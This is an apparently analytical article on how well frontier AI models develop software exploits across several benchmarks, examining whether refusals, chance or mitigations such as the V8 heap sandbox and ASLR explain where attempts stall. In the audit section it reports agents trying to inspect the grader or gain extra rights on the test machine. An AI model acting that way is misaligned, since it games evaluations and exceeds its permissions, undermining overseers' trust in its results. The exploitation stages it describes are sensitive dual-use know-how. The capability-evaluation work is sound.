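| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 | 0% |

Four of the seven models kept none of their successes. The two leading models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, kept some in every domain. Mythos Preview kept a larger share of its V8 successes (45%, compared with 11% for GPT-5.5), but GPT-5.5 kept more successes in the kernel (eight, compared with three).

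The V8 figure is surprisingly high, given that the heap sandbox is meant to stop this kind of attack. Wang and colleagues explain that models escaped the sandbox with known techniques. The V8 tasks also include some flaws in the sandbox itself, which may account for some of the 17.

GPT-5.4 turned a crash in a debug build of V8 into code execution. With ASLR on, its exploit could no longer reliably find the addresses it needed. The heap sandbox and a second sandbox around the part of the browser that displays web pages then jointly blocked the later steps to code execution.

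The drop reflects the strength of the mitigations as well as the models' skill. Human experts would also write fewer exploits with the mitigations on. In some cases, the mitigations may make the bug impossible to exploit by itself. For example, if an ordinary program can't create user namespaces, it may be unable to reach the flawed kernel code. In its account of two V8 flaws that GPT-5.6-Cyber found, OpenAI notes that escaping the heap sandbox would generally take a second vulnerability.

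### Whether refusals could cause the drop

Refusals are unlikely to explain these losses, because the request barely changes when the defences are on. They would explain Mythos Preview's result only if the model had refused 112 tasks for which it had previously produced a working exploit.

However, turning on the target's usual defences does change the request a little. The target looks more like a real system, and a model might become more cautious when it realises that it has to defeat the defences. Wang and colleagues give refusal counts for the main runs but no separate ones for the re-runs, so they don't directly rule this out.

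The pattern across models makes a refusal explanation less plausible. The stronger a model was with the defences off, the larger the share of its successes it kept with them on. The share also differed between models from the same company. Anthropic's Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes and its Opus 4.6 kept none, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept 18% and its GPT-5.4 kept 6%. A gap in skill explains this pattern more simply than refusals do. For refusals to explain it, both companies would have to have made their weaker models much more wary when the defences were on, even though those models were willing to exploit the same bugs with the defences off.

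### How much of the drop is due to chance

More seriously, the researchers re-ran only the tasks that each model had already solved. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 200 tasks. It will solve about 100 of them the first time. If researchers then re-run only those 100 under identical conditions, it will solve about 50, and its score will appear to have halved. The model would also solve about 50 of the 100 tasks it failed the first time, which would offset the loss, but those tasks are not re-run.

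The number of Mythos Preview's 112 losses that can be attributed to the defences depends on how many of its 157 successes would have recurred with the defences still off. If about 126 (80%) would have recurred, chance accounts for about 31 of the losses and the defences for about 81. If only 50% would have, the split is about 78 to chance and 34 to the defences.

The six-hour run gives a rough idea of the true figure. According to Berkeley RDI's newsletter, Mythos Preview solved 204 tasks in that run, presumably with the defences off as in the main results. Wang and colleagues count 239 different tasks solved across all models and runs. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks in its original run, so the two runs must share at least 122 (157 + 204 − 239). At least 122 of the 157 original successes, or about 78%, therefore recurred in the longer run, compared with 29% when the defences were on.

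The longer run had an unfair advantage, because some of the 122 may have come after two hours. By then, it had 127 successes in total. If the setup was otherwise the same, at least 30 of the original 157 did not recur within two hours, and Mythos Preview could easily have lost that many by chance in the re-run with defences.

It is much more likely that most of the repeats came early and the defences caused a large part of the drop than that chance explains all of it. The totals alone don't rule out chance, but Mythos Preview would have had to solve 82 new tasks in the first two hours of the longer run, and then spend more than two hours each on 77 tasks that it had previously finished in less.

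There is no such check for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4, but at least 50 of GPT-5.4's 54 successes were on tasks that Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 also solved. This suggests that many of these tasks were fairly easy and that GPT-5.4 did not solve them just by luck. Chance alone is therefore very unlikely to have left only three of the 54 successes.

The weakest models had too few successes for any one model's result to be strong evidence. If each success had a 50% chance of recurring, GLM-5.1 would lose all four of its successes through bad luck about 6% of the time. At a 30% chance, this would happen 24% of the time. Opus 4.6's drop from 15 to zero is harder to attribute to luck, since even at 30% it would happen less than 1% of the time.

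Re-running the solved tasks with the defences off, under the same two-hour limit, would settle this. The real effect of the defences would be the share solved again with the defences off minus the share solved again with them on. Several runs of each would be better than one. Anthropic did something similar when it tested its models on ExploitBench, running three trials of each version of the test.

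Researchers should also re-run a random sample of the failed tasks with the defences on, to find successes that the original selection missed. ExploitGym has a separate switch for each defence, so they could turn on the heap sandbox without ASLR, or ASLR without the sandbox, and see which one stops each model. Counting refusals in all these runs would show whether any model refuses more often when the target is better defended.

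## Measurements of the stage at which attempts fail

ExploitGym scores attempts only as pass or fail, so an immediate refusal and a failure at the last step get the same score. A test that also scores partial progress can distinguish them. A model that refuses openly should stop near the start, before producing anything an attacker could use. If a model instead triggers the bug and builds exploit primitives from it before getting stuck, a lack of skill is the more likely cause, because a refusal should have prevented that earlier work.

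This reasoning fails if a refusal or an output filter stopped the model at a late stage. That is more likely if the stage looks more harmful than the one before it, rather than only being harder.

### How ExploitBench scores partial progress

ExploitBench, from May 2026, uses 41 known V8 bugs and leaves the heap sandbox and V8's other production defences on. Lee and Brumley explain on the benchmark's website, *Real exploitation is a ladder*, that they chose the bugs from the V8 security team's record of flaws that people have already exploited, so unexploitable bugs are a much smaller worry than in ExploitGym. Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of a bug like these, even after the patch is public, which gives some idea of how hard the work is.

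Each model gets three runs of 300 turns per bug. It can submit code for grading as often as it likes, and it keeps credit for each of the 16 capabilities that any submission demonstrates. A primitive earns credit only if it works in all three of the grader's rounds. This requirement probably lowers the counts most at the later stages.

The instructions at the start of a run list the capabilities, up to code execution, and tell the model not to give up on the exploit. A model inclined to refuse this kind of work would have reason to do so in the first few turns.

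Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports each model's average share of the 16 capabilities. That average doesn't show the stage at which a model stopped. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 2 out of 16 on most of the bugs just by getting the faulty code to run. To see where attempts fail, it is more useful to count the bugs on which a model reached each stage.

### Where the models stopped

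The patch shows the model where the faulty code is, and every model executed that code for at least 38 of the 41 bugs. The table shows the number of bugs for which each model got past this stage in at least one of its three runs with the plain scaffold.

| Model | Bug triggered | Primitives inside the sandbox | Primitives beyond the sandbox | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
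| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weakest models triggered some bugs but built no primitives. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 built primitives for 10 to 16 bugs but almost never escaped the sandbox, a step that Cheng and colleagues call the "next capability cliff". Only Mythos Preview regularly went further.

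Anthropic's four models rank roughly by size, with Mythos Preview first, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 close together, and Haiku 4.5 last. Refusals probably don't explain this order, because Haiku 4.5 would have to refuse the most, and it got the faulty code to run on 40 bugs.

Of the 35 bugs for which Mythos Preview had primitives inside the sandbox, it escaped on 21 (60%) and failed at that stage on the other 14. GPT-5.5 escaped on 2 of 13 (15%), and no other public model escaped. Lee and Brumley put Mythos Preview's escape rate at "essentially 1", but they calculate it only over the 21 bugs where the model had already escaped, which all but guarantees that result. Mythos Preview went on to achieve code execution on 18 of those 21 bugs.

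The rates are lower for single runs because the table reports the best of three. Mythos Preview built primitives inside the sandbox in 99 runs and beyond it in 41. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 built them inside the sandbox in a combined 80 runs and beyond it in two. At Mythos Preview's rate, about 33 of those 80 runs would have built primitives beyond the sandbox (80 × 41/99).

These comparisons test each model on a different set of bugs, the ones for which it built primitives. The website's bug-by-bug results allow a fairer comparison on the same bugs. On the 13 bugs where GPT-5.5 had primitives inside the sandbox, Mythos Preview got beyond the sandbox on nine and gained code execution on seven. GPT-5.5 got beyond the sandbox on two and gained code execution on none.

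Some of the 41 bugs may not allow an escape without a second flaw. But Mythos Preview escaped on 30 of them, including 12 of GPT-5.5's 13, counting its later runs with automatic coaching. So an inescapable sandbox can't explain most of GPT-5.5's failures there.

Success also depended on the type of bug, which we wouldn't expect if refusals were causing the failures. Several public models built primitives from type-confusion bugs in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact language that browsers run alongside JavaScript. In these bugs, V8 mistakes one kind of data for another. Lee and Brumley report that no public model built primitives from bugs in V8's just-in-time compiler, which turns heavily used JavaScript into faster machine code while the page runs.

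They explain that the WebAssembly bugs are in a small, self-contained part of V8, while compiler bugs depend on how several optimisation steps interact and on when the compiler runs. Compiler bugs also crash V8 less often, so the model gets less feedback. A request to exploit one kind looks no more malicious than a request to exploit the other. Mythos Preview gained code execution with both kinds of bug.

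The public exploits for a V8 bug from 2023 worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee, who has won several V8 exploit contests, as writing that he and the developer of an earlier exploit had discussed the same plan and dismissed it as too complex.

### Whether refusals could have stopped them

It is less clear which safeguards were on during these runs. Lee and Brumley write in their paper that they used the eight public models through "general APIs", which sounds like ordinary access with the filters on. On the website, they state that they had joined OpenAI's and Anthropic's cyber access programmes, and that this kept policy refusals from interfering with the tests. Both statements can be true, because an approved account may use the same API as everyone else. But Lee and Brumley don't specify which filters were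 off, and they mention no similar arrangement for Gemini, GLM, Kimi or MiniMax.

GPT-5.5's results show that filters didn't block the early stages of its ExploitBench runs. It got the faulty code to run in 121 of its 123 runs, after 62 turns on average. In 31 runs it went on to build primitives, the first after 155 turns on average. In ExploitGym, by contrast, OpenAI's default filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first tool call in 88% of cases. Filters that strict would have ended nearly all of the ExploitBench runs much earlier, so GPT-5.5 must have had looser access or the filters must have treated ExploitBench differently.

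The safeguards on the Claude models are harder to determine, because Anthropic ran the models on its own systems and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley for checking, and neither side has stated the settings. Opus 4.7 reached the faulty code in 122 of 123 runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 120, so if filters were on, they rarely stopped either model early. Anthropic had also tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber ability in training, which complicates its result.

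Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the faulty code in only 90 of its runs, so early refusals may have stopped more of its runs than other models' runs. API failures probably account for some of the 33 runs that didn't reach it, because Lee and Brumley mention that such failures cut Gemini's runs short. Gemini also built primitives inside the sandbox for 16 bugs, more than any other public model. Even if refusals ended some runs early, they don't explain why it never escaped the sandbox on those 16 bugs.

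### What the audit recorded

Lee and Brumley also used a program to check the finished runs for signs of cheating, refusal and technical faults. Their paper gives results for 615 runs with the plain scaffold. Five models would produce that many runs (5 × 41 × 3), so the figure probably covers the five models that Anthropic did not run.

The paper doesn't report the number of refusals, but the published figures allow an estimate. The program produced 444 medium-severity findings, 429 of which were submissions with a fixed memory address written into the code. Lee and Brumley list only two medium-severity checks on the website, one for fixed addresses and one for refusal language such as "I can't help with that". If the paper used the same list, the remaining 15 findings are for refusal language and come from at most 15 of the 615 runs, or 2.4%.

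Even if all 15 runs with recorded refusal language came from GPT-5.5, none of its other 108 runs reached code execution. It would be odd if those 15 were the ones that would otherwise have succeeded.

The program also checks whether the provider substituted a different model, as some cyber filters do. Lee and Brumley treat a substitution as a high-severity finding and exclude the run. They attribute all 21 high-severity findings in the paper to other behaviour, so the audited runs seem to contain no substitutions. However, the paper doesn't give the number of runs they excluded beforehand.

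A search for refusal phrases would miss a model that holds back without saying so. But in many cases the model had found or guessed a memory address and copied it into its exploit code, which then failed when the grader rearranged memory. This is some evidence against holding back, because a model has to write and submit exploit code to make that mistake. In 19 of the high-severity findings, the agents had tried to inspect the grader or gain extra rights on the test machine, which doesn't look like reluctance.

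Late refusals also don't explain the results well. The grader tests primitives inside and outside the sandbox in nearly the same way, and the main difference is where the memory is. A model trained to refuse exploit work would be unlikely to build a primitive inside the sandbox and then refuse to build one outside it. Running instructions of the attacker's choice is more obviously dangerous, but most of the public models never got far enough to attempt it.

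With the plain scaffold, GPT-5.5 once demonstrated every capability except code execution on a WebAssembly bug, which is what a last-minute refusal would look like. But it completed the same exploit when Lee and Brumley ran it in Codex, OpenAI's command-line coding tool. It had also captured 210 flags in ExploitGym, each of which required code execution, so it did not generally refuse to take the final step.

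### Coaching and Codex

In early tests, some models stopped before using all their turns. This could be poor judgement or an unstated refusal, so Lee and Brumley repeated the benchmark with automatic coaching. The scaffold reminds the model to submit its work after 50 turns without grading, tells it to consolidate when three-quarters of the turns are gone, and asks it to continue if it stops early. No person is involved, although The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* describes the messages as human hints.

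With coaching, GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox for 22 bugs instead of 13, and Kimi K2.6 for three instead of none. Opus 4.7 stayed at 12, though it got beyond the sandbox on one bug, and Sonnet 4.6 fell from 10 to nine. Gemini dropped from 16 to eight, but API failures roughly tripled in its coached runs, so the drop is weak evidence about its skill.

Mythos Preview got beyond the sandbox on 27 bugs in one set of runs and 21 in the other, but gained code execution on 16 and 18 respectively. It gained code execution on 21 different bugs in total, 13 of them in both sets. Even with three attempts each time, the results seem to depend a fair amount on chance, so small differences between models at the last stages mean little.

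Lee and Brumley also tested GPT-5.5 with Codex, which manages long sessions for the model by, for example, condensing earlier work. The first three setups below come from the paper, and the fourth comes from the bug-by-bug results they had posted on the website by June 2026.

| GPT-5.5 setup | Primitives inside the sandbox | Primitives beyond the sandbox | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scaffold | 13 | 2 | 0 |
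| Plain scaffold with coaching | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Codex | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Codex with coaching | 32 | 10 | 2 |

With the combined setup, GPT-5.5 got beyond the sandbox on 10 bugs, so weak elicitation in the first three setups had led to a large underestimate of its ability. From those three alone, Lee and Brumley reasonably conclude that neither coaching nor Codex does much to get GPT-5.5 out of the sandbox. Codex added one code execution, on the bug that GPT-5.5 had nearly completed before, and cut the average cost of a run from $51 to $10.

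It also brought GPT-5.5 close to Mythos Preview at the middle stage. GPT-5.5 obtained primitives inside the sandbox for 32 bugs, compared with 35 for Mythos Preview. The remaining large gap was in the last stages, where Mythos Preview gained code execution on 18 bugs with only the plain scaffold.

The eight bugs where coached GPT-5.5 escaped the sandbox but did not reach code execution are harder to interpret. Coaching might have overcome some reluctance as well as some early quitting, and no refusal count is available for these runs. Still, a refusal at the final step is unlikely given the ExploitGym flags, and GPT-5.5 did reach code execution on two other bugs.

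Brumley, who is chief AI and science officer at the security company Bugcrowd, writes in the company's post on the benchmark that GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox for around 50% of the vulnerabilities. The published results don't support this figure. Across all four setups, GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox on 10 of the 41 bugs, or 24%, while Mythos Preview did so on about half.

### Whether the models ran out of turns

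Lee and Brumley argue that the test's 300-turn limit does not explain why models stalled and scored low. Mythos Preview finished within the same limit, usually between turns 110 and 200. The stalled runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left, whereas a shortage of turns would have made most of them end at the limit. Each further step also took roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, which Lee and Brumley see as a sign that the models lacked the required reasoning.

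The second argument is the best of the three, but it doesn't explain why the models stopped with turns to spare. The effect of coaching is a partial answer. When the scaffold prompted GPT-5.5 to keep going, the model built more primitives inside the sandbox but still rarely escaped until it also had Codex.

The tenfold increase doesn't match the paper's averages. On average, Mythos Preview reached the faulty code after 63 turns, built its first primitives inside the sandbox after 139, and built its first outside the sandbox after 206. If the number of turns needed did grow tenfold at each step, the turn limit would be a more plausible explanation, because a model could need thousands of turns for the next step.

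The averages suggest that the other models had time to go further. In the runs where they built their first primitives, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 took 155 to 172 turns on average, which left them about 130 to 145 turns. Mythos Preview's averages for the two kinds of primitive are 67 turns apart, although they come from different sets of runs.

The same number of turns doesn't mean the same effort, however, because a model can think for longer in a single turn. The average run cost about $204 for Mythos Preview and $51 for GPT-5.5, though their prices per word also differ. The turn limit seems to matter for some newer models, since GPT-5.6-Cyber narrowed its deficit on ExploitBench when OpenAI allowed 600 turns. For the public models of May 2026, having too few turns probably explains some failures, but not why progress almost completely stopped at the sandbox.

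### A similar stall in hacking competitions

*Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a poster by Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, reports that agents stalled at a similar point on smaller targets. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3, on 28 binary exploitation challenges from public hacking competitions. The competitions ran from September 2025 to March 2026, after both models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have seen the solutions.

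Each agent had up to three one-hour attempts. The challenges did not include a description of the flaw, so the agents had to find it as well as exploit it. Two experienced exploit developers read the logs of the failed attempts and identified the last stage the agent had completed. The table shows the number of challenges on which each agent reached each stage.

| Stage | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.3) |
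|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw | 27 | 26 |
| Showed that it was real | 26 | 26 |
| Recovered a randomised address | 15 | 18 |
| Built primitives | 12 | 19 |
| Solved the challenge | 11 (39%) | 16 (57%) |

More attempts fail at recovering an address that ASLR has randomised than at any other stage. Claude Code had recovered an address in only four of the 17 challenges it failed, and Codex in two of its 12. After recovering an address, the agents usually solved the challenge. Claude Code did so in 11 of 15 cases and Codex in 16 of 18. This fits the ExploitGym results, in which Opus 4.6 lost all 15 of its successes when the standard defences were switched on.

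Fujiwara and colleagues found two common mistakes. The first was trying to go straight from the flaw to code execution. In one challenge, Codex gained control of where the program would continue but hadn't recovered an address to send it to, and it ran out of time redesigning the exploit. The second was triggering the flaw in a way that damaged the program's record of which memory was free, so later steps failed for reasons the agent didn't recognise. In one such case, Claude Code repeated a failing approach.

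The second mistake helps explain why the agents did badly on challenges involving the heap, the memory that a program requests while it runs. Claude Code solved none of the seven heap challenges and Codex solved two. Of the other 10 challenges involving ordinary programs, Claude Code solved seven and Codex solved nine. The goal and the competition setting were the same, so the heap challenges would not obviously provoke more refusals.

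The researchers don't mention access programmes, filters or refusals, and their list of stages has no category for a run that ended in a refusal. Such a run would appear in the table as a failure at the next stage. But the agents found the flaw in almost every challenge and usually wrote an input that proved it. Filters as strict as those that stopped GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym would have prevented most of this work. Competition challenges also look less suspicious than attacks on real software, which probably makes refusals less common.

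The challenges here are also much easier than real targets. Opus 4.6 solved three of the six Linux kernel challenges but only one of 193 kernel tasks in ExploitGym. The two agents solved none of the three challenges involving JavaScript engines, but three is too few to say much about V8.

When the researchers extended the time limit to two hours for the challenges the agents had failed, Claude Code's total rose from 11 to 16 and Codex's from 16 to 23, or 82% of the set. Some of this gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the extra time, because the agents retried only their failures. The hardest heap and kernel challenges remained unsolved.

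For eight of the hardest challenges, the researchers then gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts. The success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%, and the agents solved five more challenges. The logs gave them no new permission to attack and, if anything, made the purpose of the task more obvious. The agents did better because they could see what had gone wrong and change their approach, so part of their weakness was diagnosing failed exploits.

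## Pre-release tests of newer models on new bugs and hardened targets

The stage-by-stage results above come from models released in May 2026 or earlier, and among those only Claude Mythos Preview regularly reached code execution on V8. Anthropic and OpenAI have since tested stronger models before release, mostly with the production filters off. Their results show how much of the weakness remains, and comparing each model with an earlier one gives more evidence about the cause.

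### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier Opus 4.6 generally had a near-zero success rate at developing exploits on its own. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

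The researchers ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview once each on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software from OSS-Fuzz. They graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached the second level about 100 times and the third level once. Mythos Preview caused more crashes at the low levels, but the larger difference was at the top level, where it took control of ten fully patched targets.

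Mythos Preview found several flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it couldn't exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. Carlini and colleagues attributed this to the kernel's layered defences. When the model started with an ordinary user account on the machine, however, it gained full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons found the two models nearly equal. Epoch AI attributes this partly to testers using an early version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. The index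 also includes web attacks and simulated networks, so it is only a rough guide to binary exploitation.

### The Firefox tests

The most detailed comparison of Anthropic's models uses flaws in Firefox. While working with Mozilla, Firefox's developer, Opus 4.6 found flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts.

Anthropic made this task into a benchmark. The model receives 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found and gets five trials starting from each, 250 in total. It has to work out which crashes are useful, then build an exploit that copies a secret to another directory, which requires code execution. A model earns half credit for controlling the processor's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on.

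The target is Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's process sandbox and some of its other defences. A full score therefore means code execution inside the engine, and an attacker would need more to take over a real user's computer.

| Model | Register control or better (of 250) | Full exploit (of 250) | Share of the first group that became full exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 210 | 181 | 86% |
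| Claude Opus 4.8 | 172 | 22 | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 225 | 221 | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 218 | 131 | 60% |

The Mythos Preview results are from April 2026. Anthropic published the other three in July, from runs with its production safeguards off.

Opus 4.8 reached register control in more than two-thirds of its trials but completed an exploit in only 22 trials. Opus 5 reached register control somewhat more often and completed six times as many exploits. Most of the improvement was therefore in turning register control into a working exploit, which is also where the public models had stalled in May.

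Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successful runs ended up exploiting the same two bugs, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for the model. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the model's rate of full exploits fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, though it still made at least partial progress in 85.2% of trials.

So the 181 exploits are poor evidence that Mythos Preview could exploit Firefox bugs in general. Without those two bugs, it usually failed too, although the remaining bugs may be much harder or even impossible to exploit. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is more reliable, because Opus 4.6 had found the crashes and still almost never turned one into a working exploit. The same caution probably applies to the later models' scores, since the benchmark starts from the same crashes.

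### Later Claude models

In July 2026, Anthropic also reported ExploitBench results for four models under identical conditions. Each model had 410 trials, with five coached and five uncoached trials on each of the 41 bugs. Anthropic kept the usual 300-turn limit but raised the time limit from five to 12 hours so that slow responses wouldn't end a run early. Its production safeguards were off.

| Model | Trials that reached code execution (of 410) | Average share of capabilities, with coaching |
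|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 132 (32%) | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 (24%) | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 (0.5%) | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 31% |

The company's OSS-Fuzz test shows a similar gap between causing crashes and exploiting them. Opus 5 caused at least a memory-safety crash on 79.4% of about 830 entry points, close to Mythos 5's 80%, but it took full control of four targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 scored on 38.5% of entry points and didn't take full control of any target.

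In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available within six to 12 months. On ExploitGym, this took about two months. Mythos Preview solved 204 of 898 tasks (22.7%) with six hours for each. In OpenAI's September comparison, Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, scored 22.0%, and OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%. Both models are widely available, but their filters block most of this work for ordinary users.

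The Claude scores on ExploitGym may be slightly too high. When Anthropic runs the test, the model under evaluation also judges whether it used the intended bug, and the Claude judge in the original study sometimes gave credit for exploiting the wrong bug.

### GPT-6 Astra on the exploit benchmarks

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on four tests of exploit development.

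| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | 41 known V8 bugs, best result from five attempts, with partial credit |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 869 tasks, code execution through the intended bug |
| V8 bugs from June to August 2026 | 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits | 39.0% | 20 bugs, code execution only |
| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | Captured flags, almost all through unknown flaws |

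OpenAI ran ExploitBench and ExploitGym without its production safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its Astra results reflect the Daybreak Blue access tier, where trained refusals may remain. The version of Astra that OpenAI launched refuses to write even demonstration exploits, so a member of the public would have got very different results.

Astra got full marks on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. Four months earlier, GPT-5.5 had needed both OpenAI's coding tool and automatic coaching to reach code execution on two of the 41 bugs. OpenAI notes that it has since adjusted its scoring and infrastructure, which raises scores slightly, but this effect is far too small to explain the difference.

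The ExploitGym scores come from a revised version of the benchmark that has 29 fewer tasks and runs entirely offline. OpenAI limited the number of tokens (the units of text a model produces) but not the time. It previously used a six-hour limit, and it says both models are fast enough that the change has little effect.

Astra's score of 42.4% is better than it looks, because many of the tasks probably can't be solved. The developers of ExploitGym told Epoch AI that they thought about 60% to 70% of the original 898 bugs allow code execution with the standard defences off. If that also holds for the revised set, Astra solved between 61% and 71% of the solvable tasks. But the improvement over earlier OpenAI models is smaller than the comparison with Sol suggests, because OpenAI had already reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, possibly on a different version of the test.

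Sandbox Bench is OpenAI's own test, with targets that resemble software the company uses to contain programs. The model gets the source code and has to break into language runtimes, programs that read complex file formats, and proxies that control outgoing network traffic. OpenAI is withholding the targets' names because all but one of the flaws were zero-days, meaning the software's developers didn't know about them. Astra broke into four of the five runtimes, five of the 14 file readers and one of the three proxies. Sol broke into one runtime.

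### Why Astra scored 100% on older bugs and 39% on recent ones

OpenAI built the set of recent V8 bugs because it suspected that Astra had seen material about the older ones. All 20 bugs in the new set became public after Astra's training data ended. The drop from 100% to 39% doesn't show how much Astra had been relying on memory, because the two figures measure different things.

On ExploitBench, a bug earns full credit if any of five attempts reaches code execution. The score on the 20 recent bugs seems to be an average over attempts. If each bug were simply counted as solved or unsolved, it would be worth five percentage points, and no whole number of solved bugs would give 39.0%. Partial credit doesn't fit Sol's score of 5.5% either, because on ExploitBench a model gets more than twice that for merely running the faulty code.

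If 39% is the average success rate per attempt, Astra must have exploited at least eight of the 20 bugs at least once, and may have exploited many more. A model with a 39% chance on every attempt at every bug would exploit about 92% of the bugs within five attempts (1 − 0.61⁵). The true figure is probably lower because bugs vary in difficulty, but the scoring method could still account for a large part of the gap.

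Familiarity also accounts for some of it. In one ExploitBench task, Astra couldn't exploit the 2023 V8 bug it was given. It then recalled a 2024 bug that was also present in that old version of V8, and used it to reach code execution. ExploitBench gives full credit for this, but ExploitGym would not. Similarly, when Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit old Linux flaws, the model referred to already published exploits in a few cases.

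But familiarity alone doesn't produce a working exploit. GPT-5.5 had presumably seen much of the same public material about V8, yet it rarely escaped the heap sandbox. Astra also outscored Sol on the recent bugs, for which neither model could have remembered an exploit. Its score was more than three times Sol's, even using Sol's higher figure.

The recent bugs may also be harder. Lee and Brumley took the older ones from a record of flaws that people had already exploited. OpenAI selected the recent ones for their high severity, and warns that some may not permit code execution under the test conditions. The targets include official Chrome releases for Linux as well as V8 on its own. Astra found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits, which suggests that the assigned bug was not always enough.

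All of these probably contributed, but we can't reliably tell how much each did from the published scores. Reporting the success rate per attempt on both sets would remove the difference in scoring. OpenAI could separate familiarity from difficulty by asking experienced exploit developers to attempt a sample of each set. If they found the recent bugs no harder, familiarity would be the better explanation for any remaining gap.

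Sol's score on the recent bugs also depends on the test's limits. Sol scored 5.5% under the standard limit of 300 turns and 11.5% with fewer limits. OpenAI considers the lower score misleading because customers don't face the 300-turn limit. Quoting only that score makes Astra's lead look twice as large as it probably is.

### Irregular's tests and OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI also had an outside security lab, Irregular, test Astra before release. The lab's report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, includes a set of short, well-defined challenges, some in vulnerability research and exploitation. Astra solved 100% of those on average and Sol solved 85%. These challenges can no longer show much difference between strong models.

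Another of Irregular's tests, FrontierCyber, is much harder. Its 226 challenges use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%).

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular assigned the difficulty levels in advance, and they are evidently only a rough guide, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. The Elite level has only seven challenges. A model with a one-in-four chance of solving each would fail all seven about 13% of the time, so the zeros don't rule out some ability at that level.

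Two of Astra's successes involved memory corruption. The model found a previously unknown flaw in the latest release of a widely used open-source database and used it to run code with the database server's privileges. It also found a previously unknown flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and reached code execution, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which an attacker would need another flaw to get past. Irregular concludes that Astra poses a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

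OpenAI nevertheless gave Astra its highest rating for cyber capability, Critical, which no earlier model had received. A model meets that threshold if it can either find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or, given only a general goal, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

The main evidence OpenAI published beyond the benchmarks is two long tests on real software, a browser and an operating system. The company's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, working copies of the software and common research tools. Astra could use the web and split the work among up to 64 copies of itself. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI didn't allow them to suggest ideas or steer the research.

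After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the production defences. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find several unknown flaws and write an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened system.

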